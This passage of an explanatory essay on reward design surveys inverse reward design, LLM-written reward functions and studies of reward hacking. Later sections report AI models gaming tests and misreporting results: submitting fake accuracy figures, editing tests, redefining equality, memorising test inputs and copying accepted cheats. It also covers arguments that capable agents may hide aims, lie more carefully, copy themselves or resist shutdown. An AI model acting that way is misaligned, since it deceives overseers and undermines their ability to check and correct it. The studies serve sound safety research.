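A small example shows how the inference works. On Alice's test map, the robot can reach the target in eight steps on dirt, or in six steps, three of them on grass. Each step gives a reward of −1. Alice can write a penalty of 2 per square of grass, which makes the robot stay on the dirt, or no penalty, which makes it cross the grass. With β = 1, the formula gives the following.

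| What Alice truly wants | True return, dirt route | True return, grass route | Chance that she writes the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass costs 2 per square | −8 | −12 | 98% |
| Grass costs nothing | −8 | −6 | 12% |

If the robot thought both rows equally likely before it saw her formula, it should now be 89% confident that she minds about grass.

The map has no lava, so every number in this table is the same whether the true lava penalty is 0 or 100. Alice's formula has no penalty for lava, but this gives the robot no evidence that lava is harmless. The robot should stay as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

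The robot can act on that uncertainty by comparing worst cases. Suppose the short route to a new target takes four steps, two of them through lava, while a detour takes eight steps on dirt. The short route returns −4 if lava is harmless and −204 if each lava square subtracts another 100. The detour returns −8 either way, so a cautious robot takes the four extra steps to avoid the risk of −204.

Calculating these probabilities exactly is hard, because the robot would have to work out how it would behave under every formula Alice might have written. One shortcut is to use inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out how Alice's formula makes it behave on the test map, then infers the reward as if it had observed an expert behave that way β times.

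In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran the robot on maps with 5% lava, after a designer had considered only dirt, grass and targets. A robot that took the written reward literally often went into the lava, while the cautious one mostly avoided it. The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed on the designer's test maps later disagreed. The written reward relied on the first sensor, but a reward that relied on the second would have worked just as well on those maps, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

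In a more realistic test, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square. It still avoided lava when the designer had fitted the reward directly to the measurements. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as a target. Caution helps much less if an earlier step has removed the evidence that something is new.

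Worst-case planning would also make the robot avoid the unfamiliar squares if they held gold instead of lava. The method assumes that the true reward function, or something close to it, is among the candidates, and that designers make random errors rather than systematic ones. The experiments used small grid worlds and no human designers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot should use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions instead of only avoiding what it doesn't know.

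### Showing the designer the right scene

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, developed a method of this kind. Instead of waiting for the designer to come across a scene where the reward fails, the program looks for informative scenes during development:

1. The designer writes weights that work in the scenes seen so far.
2. The program uses the inverse reward design formula to work out which true weights are plausible.
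3. It considers many possible new scenes and estimates how much the designer's answer in each would narrow down the plausible weights.
4. It shows the designer the most informative scene, and the designer revises the weights.

A good scene for step 3 is one where different plausible sets of weights make the car drive differently. The current weights are also more likely to be wrong in such a scene. An empty road is a poor choice if every plausible set of weights makes the car drive the same way there.

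He and Dragan tried this on a simplified driving task in which a car must merge into the left lane past other vehicles and traffic cones. The reward was a weighted sum of six terms, including speed, control effort and closeness to other cars. With simulated designers, the method found good weights faster than showing random scenes or the most crowded ones did. Some of the useful scenes looked easy, including a nearly empty road with two other vehicles where the car crashed.

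They then asked 14 robotics experts to design rewards over four rounds, with scenes chosen in each of the three ways. No true reward function was available, so the researchers counted seven kinds of violation, including collisions, leaving the road and stopping. The rewards designed with the program's scenes led to the fewest violations on average in scenes that the designers had not seen. The experts also rated the car's behaviour as worse in the program's scenes than in the crowded ones, so the program was better at finding faults. A search for rule violations would have missed some of the scenes that the experts rated as most revealing, such as one in which a car narrowly avoided a collision without breaking any of the seven rules.

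The study is encouraging but small. The experts came from the researchers' own university, and the task had only six weights. The program also has to plan a drive for every plausible set of weights in every candidate scene, so 1,000 sets and 100 scenes would require 100,000 plans before the first question. That is feasible with a fast planner but not with a policy as slow to train as GT Sophy's. The program can also propose only scenes that its simulator can produce, so it can't ask an engineer about anything the simulator lacks, such as lava.

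### Letting a language model run the loop

A language model can take over the designer's part in trial and error by writing the reward function as a computer program, reading the results and revising it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, established this approach with GPT-4 and simulated robots. Eureka works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the simulator's code and a short description of the task, and writes 16 reward functions.
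2. A learning algorithm trains a policy on each one that runs.
3. The benchmark's own task metric, such as whether the robot completed the task, scores each policy.
4. GPT-4 gets the best reward function back with a record of how each term changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

Eureka repeats this for five rounds and makes five separate attempts at each task, so it can train up to 400 policies per task. The record of individual terms is important because the final score alone doesn't show which term caused a problem. Without this record, Eureka's average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

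Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by the benchmarks' own designers on 24 of 29 tasks, which covered ten kinds of robot. Many of its functions were little like the human ones. Eureka did better when it started from a human-written function, even a poor one, than when it started from nothing. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at knowing which quantities a reward should include but less good at combining them, so Eureka may be most useful as an aid to them.

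Eureka kept the best of hundreds of candidate reward functions, judged by the same task metric that decided the comparison, while the human designers had each supplied one finished function. Retraining the chosen rewards from scratch guards against a single lucky run, but Eureka's main advantage may still be the number of attempts. The comparison therefore does not show that GPT-4 understands the tasks better than people do.

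Later work has tried to make better use of those attempts. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) arranges all the reward functions tried so far in a tree, so the search can return to an older one when a newer line stops improving. At each step the language model may change a function's terms, change only its weights, combine it with another good one, learn from the history of its branch, or write a deliberately different one.

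The scores cover seven tasks, with 80 reward functions each, on a scale where training directly on the task metric scores 0 and the human-written reward scores 1. One task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet, dominates the averages because the human reward did so badly that RF-Agent, with GPT-4o, scored above 10. The last column leaves that task out.

| System | Language model | Average, seven tasks | Average without the cabinet |
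|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| RF-Agent | GPT-4o-mini | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| Eureka | GPT-4o | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent | GPT-4o | 2.68 | 1.34 |

A gain of about a third over human designs is still substantial, but much smaller than the headline average. For Eureka, switching to the stronger language model helped nearly as much as the better search did, so these systems should improve as language models do. On ten harder tasks with two robot hands, Gao and colleagues allowed 512 reward functions per task. They say the main limitation is having to train so many policies.

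### When a model watches the video

Eureka and RF-Agent need a task metric, and a metric can miss what people care about. Ma and colleagues, who developed Eureka, showed this with a simulated humanoid it had trained to run. They replaced the automatic feedback with a person's written comments on how the running looked. The resulting policy ran a little slower, but a large majority of 20 people preferred it to the one that scored best on the metric.

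Two systems from 2026 use a model that can interpret video to observe how policies behave. In the Reward Design Agent (RDA), by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5 both writes the rewards and judges the results. It splits an instruction into smaller steps, watches each policy attempt them, scores every step as failed, partly done or done, and explains what went wrong.

In one task, a humanoid had to stand behind a package and push it to a target. An early policy succeeded by having the humanoid lean on the package with its chest. GPT-5 detected the weak hand contact and rewrote the reward so that moving the package earned points in proportion to the contact made by whichever hand was making less. Pushing with one hand or the chest then earned almost nothing for progress. The task metric would not have prompted this change, because the package was already reaching the target.

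RDA trained 20 policies for each tabletop task and 40 for each humanoid task. On 12 tabletop tasks it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 87% for Eureka and 74% for human-written rewards. On four humanoid tasks it succeeded 42% of the time, slightly less often than Eureka but far above the 8% for human-written rewards. Its main advantage over Eureka was in following the instructions, with a score of 0.70 on the humanoid tasks compared with Eureka's 0.47. But those scores came from GPT-4.1, another model by the same developer, so they show agreement between two models' judgements.

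*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia et al., 2026) kept the roles more separate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rewards, Gemini 3.1 Pro watched the videos during the search, and three other models rated the final policies. People also compared ROOT's policies side by side with those from a competing automated method on three unusual gaits, including an ant-like robot crawling sideways like a crab. When they had a preference, they chose ROOT's policy in 51% to 63% of comparisons.

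The three models also favoured ROOT on these gaits, but by more than the people's choices would suggest. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated it 0.7 to 1.5 points above the average competitor. ROOT's researchers do not report how often a model and a person agree about the same video, so the only direct evidence of agreement is that both groups favoured ROOT.

Measurements of the robots' movements give another reason for caution. These results are for a four-legged robot told to trot, or move diagonally opposite legs together.

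| Method | Models' rating of the video, out of 5 | Measured quality of the trot |
|---|---|---|
| ROOT | 4.67 | 87% |
| Language2Reward | 4.61 | 10% |
| LAPP | 3.94 | 0% |

The measured figure multiplies scores for staying upright, keeping to the right speed, moving the correct legs together and moving smoothly, so a low figure doesn't always mean bad footwork. Even so, the models could barely distinguish the first two. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that video ratings alone can't establish correct coordination.

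The measurements are an imperfect standard too. For the crab crawl, a competing method matched the intended footfalls 65% of the time and ROOT only 48%, yet people preferred ROOT to the competitors overall. People also disagree about how natural a robot looks, as the two raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* did, so no model could agree closely with all of them.

| System | Writes the reward | Judges behaviour during the search | Policies trained per task | Result against human-written rewards |
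|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | GPT-4 | Task metric | Up to 400 | Equal or better on 24 of 29 tasks |
| RF-Agent | GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini | Task metric | 80 or 512 | Better on all seven tasks in the first group, with GPT-4o |
| RDA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, mainly from video | 20 or 40 | Success of 90% against 74% (tabletop) and 42% against 8% (humanoid) |
| ROOT | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, from video | A fixed budget | A more regular trot on a real robot |

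### Who judges the outcome now?

All of these methods depend on people's judgement of outcomes, but they use it at different points. In inverse reinforcement learning, developers use their judgement to choose whose behaviour to copy. A company that records cautious drivers will get a different objective from one that records taxi drivers in a hurry. Comparisons spread the judgement over many raters, each answering a small question, so the result depends less on one engineer's taste and more on who the raters are.

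Inverse reward design assumes that the designer's judgement is sound on the tested maps. If Alice approved a route on one of them without noticing that it crossed a flower bed, the robot would take her approval as evidence that she doesn't care about flowers. With He and Dragan's method, the designer still has to look at scenes just as carefully, but the method chooses scenes that are likely to reveal something.

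Eureka and RF-Agent come closest to removing people from the loop because a formula scores every policy, but somebody had to write that formula. In one of RDA's tabletop tasks, for example, a robot has to plug in a charger, and the benchmark counts a success when the plug is within 5 millimetres and about 11 degrees of its proper position. People can easily agree on such a standard in advance, so a program can safely run hundreds of attempts against it. There is no similar standard for a natural gait or a comfortable ride.

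With RDA and ROOT, no person needs to watch the robot during the search. Human judgement enters through the written instruction and through whatever the model learned in training about how a trot or a gentle push should look. A team can check how far to trust the model's judgements by having people score a sample of the same videos. This would take a few hours, while a complete RDA search for one humanoid task takes 240 to 360 GPU-hours.

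## When does checking outcomes stop being enough?

Judging a reward function by its results works only if bad results are visible and survivable. The designer also needs time to revise the function before the damage grows, and behaviour in testing has to resemble behaviour in use.

### What iteration needs

Checking outcomes is not enough when a failure looks like a success. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which a language model had to prepare data, train a classifier and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions and found that it never opened the classifier file. It then submitted an empty file with made-up accuracy figures and passed every automated check. A developer with only those checks would have rewarded the submission, but Thaman caught the fake because a separate grader recalculated the results on hidden data.

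Checking outcomes is also enough only when failures do little harm. Knox and colleagues found reward functions for driving that scored crashing above staying parked, but these injured nobody because the cars were simulated. On real roads, rare failures are the hardest to handle. If a policy makes a certain mistake once in 10,000 trips, a developer who tests it on 1,000 trips has a 90% chance of never seeing the mistake, and would need about 30,000 trips for a 95% chance of seeing it. The developer can release the policy and fix the mistake later if it only scratches a bumper, but even one occurrence is too many if it kills someone.

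A failure does damage until somebody fixes it. A program that loses $1,000 an hour costs its owner up to $24,000 if someone checks it daily, and up to $168,000 if they check weekly. Fixing the reward function may take longer than noticing the problem, since each policy for GT Sophy needed a week or more of training. The owner can switch the old policy off in the meantime, but that can't undo harm such as a leaked password.

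Tests can differ from real use in several ways. Booth and colleagues showed that designers overfit reward functions to one test setting. A test may also be too easy to reveal cheating. Thaman made harder versions of each task, with more data and tighter limits but the same loopholes, and all 13 models cheated more often on them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on none of the standard tasks and 1.8% of the harder ones, though that difference is too small to be conclusive for a single model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

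### Stronger optimisers

A reward function that works with a weak optimiser can fail with a strong one, because the strong one finds behaviour the weak one missed. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in four simulated environments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote a "true" reward for each task and nine flawed versions in total, then trained neural networks on the flawed versions. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

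| Task | Flaw in the training reward | True reward as the networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of travel time | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Sudden fall |
| Covid restrictions | Weight on health too small | No fall |
| Covid restrictions | Political cost left out | Sudden fall |
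| The video game Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | No fall |
| The video game Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No fall |
| Insulin doses | Health risk in place of cost | Fall, but not sudden |

In one of the traffic tasks, a neural network controlled a car joining a highway. It was rewarded for the average speed of all the cars, but the true reward depended on their travel times. With small networks, the car slowed the others slightly and merged. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the ramp.

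To see why this scores well, suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 travel at 24 metres per second. If it stays on the ramp, the other 20 travel at 26, so the average speed across all 21 cars rises to 24.8. But the average time to travel one kilometre is 42 seconds if the car merges right away, and about 67 seconds if it waits ten minutes first. A designer who checked only the average speed would think the larger network was better.

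The flaws in the rewards were not obvious, because in most of the tasks, behaviour that scored higher on the flawed reward also tended to score higher on the true one, even in policies that had gone wrong. Results from smaller networks also gave little warning of the sudden falls. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. But every detector had at least one task on which it gave a bad policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%.

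The count of five falls in nine depends on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. In the insulin task, they chose the cost to a patient who has trouble paying. The larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which counted as a failure. An emergency visit was priced at $1,350 and insulin at $0.32 a unit, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units. A patient with good insurance might well prefer the larger networks' policy. The highway example is more convincing, because few people would want a car to stay on the ramp.

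Newer experiments also found that language models can take a while to exploit a flaw in their reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in the training reward, such as extra points for answers that praise themselves. After a certain point in training, the flawed reward kept rising while a clean version of it levelled off or fell. That point came much later in some runs than in others. In two settings the models never exploited the bias, perhaps because they rarely produced the behaviour it rewarded. So a designer who sees no cheating in a short training run can't conclude that the reward is sound.

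*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports something like a size threshold for cheating. A model with 1.5 billion parameters cheated at a rate of 8%, while models from three families with 7 or 8 billion parameters cheated at rates of 45% to 50%. The larger models were also much better at explaining how the scoring differed from the real task. The comparison covers too few sizes to show whether the change between them is sudden.

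### When is a proxy completely safe?

A designer might hope to avoid such surprises with a proxy that is simpler than the true reward but never misleading. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that this is almost never possible if every policy is allowed. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π₁ and π₂, that it ranks the wrong way round:

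J_proxy(π₁) > J_proxy(π₂), but J_true(π₁) < J_true(π₂)

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe, provided the robot always makes the same choice about each room. It ignores the kitchen, but the value of that one room can't outweigh a difference in the rooms it counts.

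The second proxy stops being safe if the robot can choose at random.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic on 50% of days | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clean the attic on 40% of days and the kitchen every day | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The proxy now gives the worse policy the higher score. Skalse and colleagues show that this problem is general. Over the set of all policies, including stochastic ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same score.

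A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Because a policy can choose actions at random, those frequencies can change by tiny amounts. Unless the proxy and the true reward rank policies identically, some tiny change will raise one return and lower the other. This holds even among policies that score close to the best on the proxy, because tiny changes are still possible among them. But for a finite list of policies that behave differently, there is always some safe proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

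The theorem doesn't show that training on a hackable proxy will go badly. One misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, however small the difference between them and however unlikely training is to find them. For example, a robot trained to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change instead. That policy would have a low proxy reward and a high true one, so the proxy is hackable, but training would be very unlikely to find it. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and leave open whether a hackable proxy can be safe under limited optimisation. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, true reward didn't fall as the networks grew for four of the nine flawed rewards.

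A designer usually can't prove that a simplified reward function is safe from its formula alone. Skalse and colleagues recommend training a policy on learned rewards in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. This is sensible, but the validation depends on failures being visible and on tests resembling real use.

### Language models that have to pass tests

Language model developers also revise their training rewards after seeing how a model behaves. For programming tasks, the reward often comes from automated tests, which are a proxy for whether the code does what the user wanted.

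In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models cheat on such tests. They changed the tests to contradict the written instructions, for example by requiring a function to classify 7 as not prime. They told the models to follow the instructions and report faulty tests, so any model that passed had cheated. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from real software projects where one expected answer was wrong, but on only 2.9% of similarly altered programming puzzles. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

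These rates come from tasks with no honest way to pass, so they don't measure how often the models cheat in ordinary work. They also vary with the set-up. On puzzles with contradictory tests, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, though o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strictest instructions. Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating on the software projects, but also made the models worse at honest tasks. Other language models, used as monitors, caught 86–89% of the cheats on puzzles but only 42–65% on the software projects, where there was more code to check.

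*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied larger programs, from a small data reader to an operating system. Coding agents could see tests of individual features, but not tests that combined features. All the agents passed nearly all of the visible tests, yet many did much worse on the hidden ones. One wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just memorised the test inputs. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

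Zhao and colleagues call this whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad, because an agent that isn't trying to cheat may still build features that work separately and fail to connect them properly. But a developer who sees only the visible tests will find that mistake as hard to spot as deliberate cheating.

It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, but newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps for stronger models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such studies, draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale, because the models also differ in training and the studies use different tasks. The results may be mixed because a more capable model is better at finding loopholes but also needs them less.

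The type of training also seems to affect how often models cheat. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models that share the same initial training. The one trained further mainly on examples cheated on 0.6% of tasks, while the one trained further with reinforcement learning cheated on 13.9%. This is good evidence, but other parts of their later training also differed. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training with an exploitable reward made some models worse at the task than they were before it.

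Cheating can also spread beyond the task where a model learned it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in a number game where they could cheat, then tested them on ordinary programming problems. One model's cheating rate on those problems rose from 4% to 41%. Thaman reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that models that learned to cheat in production training on coding tasks could also show broader misalignment in some evaluations, including pretending to share their developers' aims and behaving in ways resembling sabotage. Some countermeasures reduced these effects. If a flawed reward can change behaviour this widely, developers need to look for its effects well outside the task it was meant for.

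### Copying an accepted cheat

A model can also learn to cheat without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents problems from *ImpossibleBench*, each with one faulty test and an explicit rule against cheating on it. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' work that automatically labeled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. These results come from several experiments, all with GPT-5.6 Luna.

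| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat after review by another AI, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

Agents cheated partly because they took acceptance to mean that cheating was allowed. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated after reading only that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Agents that saw the cheat also learned a method that worked, which may be why many copied it even after a rejection. This is a problem for iteration because catching a failure does not undo its influence on agents that have already seen it.

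Vaid also placed one cheating agent in networks of 256, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours and no work was labelled as accepted. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but warnings from honest agents kept it at 12%. Warnings work much better before the system approves a cheat than afterwards. In teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record already marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

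More encouragingly, none of the 3,055 network agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments used only programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they don't show how often such cheating happens in real teams of agents. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

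### Does reward design need its own field?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes trial-and-error reward design as "the usual agent debugging loop". It relies on developers being able to switch off an agent that misbehaves and change its reward. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes calls this a great approach for today but argues that it will eventually fail in a way developers can't reverse. An agent that is good enough at planning will treat being switched off as an obstacle. It may then hide its aims or copy itself somewhere its developers can't reach, and by that point it would be too late to change the reward.

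Byrnes is responding to David Silver and Richard Sutton, who propose building rewards from measurements of the world and adjusting them with feedback from users. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might be based on heart rate, sleep and steps. Byrnes points out that an agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker. A capable agent could also force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from changing the reward. User feedback can correct the problem of false step counts, but only if the agent hasn't interfered with the feedback.

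In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes observes that a penalty for lying is a penalty for getting caught lying. Suppose a lie gains an agent 1 point, and developers subtract 5 points whenever they catch one. If they catch one lie in 10, a lie gains the agent an average of 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points. Raising the penalty to 20 changes the average to 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1. But if the agent learns to lie so that developers catch only one lie in 50, the average rises to 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6. Raising the penalty therefore gives the agent a reason either to be honest or to lie more carefully.

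Byrnes concludes that reward design for very capable agents is an unsolved technical problem that needs its own field of research. One approach Byrnes suggests is to study how the human brain's reward system leads people to care about others and follow norms, though Byrnes admits that nobody yet knows how it does this.

An obvious objection is that Byrnes is predicting how agents that nobody has built will behave. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" even in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. The host of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* sought the interview after finding that the coding agent Claude Code had become much more capable while staying friendly and easy to correct.

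Byrnes answers that language models learn most of their behaviour from human text, so their kind behaviour is some evidence that the goodness is real, whereas agents that learn mainly from rewards would have no such starting point. Thaman's comparison of the two DeepSeek models fits this concern, but cheating on a programming task is still far from planning to escape one's developers.

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, disputes that an agent will necessarily try to maximise its reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever led to it, and so "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the robot's habits of noticing rubbish and picking it up. Even if the robot later learns about the button, it has no particular reason to want to press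 it. Similarly, many people avoid addictive drugs they know would be very rewarding.

On this view, designers should ask what habits a reward will build instead of looking for a formula that is safe to maximise. This fits a result from Singh and colleagues, in which the best reward function for a simulated creature made no sense as a list of preferences but taught the creature to eat and drink.

Turner's argument does not apply to every optimiser. Motion planners and portfolio software search for the option with the best score, so errors in their formulas directly affect what they choose. Turner was writing about learning algorithms that strengthen successful actions without planning ahead, and had not analysed systems that start from a trained language model. A flawed reward can also do harm even if it never becomes the agent's goal. If made-up results earn reward, training will make the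 agent more likely to invent them. A perfect formula matters less on Turner's account, but designers still need to avoid rewarding the wrong actions.

Byrnes also uses the drug example, but as a warning that if people can learn to avoid something their reward system favours, a programmer can't easily use the reward function alone to predict what an agent will want. Turner takes this as a reason to study the agent's habits, while Byrnes sees it as a second problem to solve alongside choosing the reward.

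Others think developers can keep improving rewards by trial and error if they also test more widely. Engineers in many fields have made complicated systems safer this way, and it has worked on several of the problems above. Two fixes reduced cheating without a new theory of rewards. When Thaman protected the files used for grading, restricted access to other files and added stricter checks, cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, with almost no loss in honest performance. Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating on contradictory software tasks from 54% to 9% by letting it stop and ask for human help.

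But these fixes addressed loopholes that researchers had already found, in tests where a failure did no lasting harm. Thaman expects diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits. Engineers also learn from failures partly because a bridge can't hide its cracks from an inspector. Wider testing helps with rare conditions and harder tasks, but less so if an agent can influence what the tests reveal.

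Byrnes and the supporters of iteration both expect iteration to keep working for now, so more successes with today's systems can't settle their disagreement. A more useful experiment would give a capable agent a reason and an opportunity to hide a fault, in a setting where its developers already know about the fault and little harm would result if the agent succeeded in hiding it.
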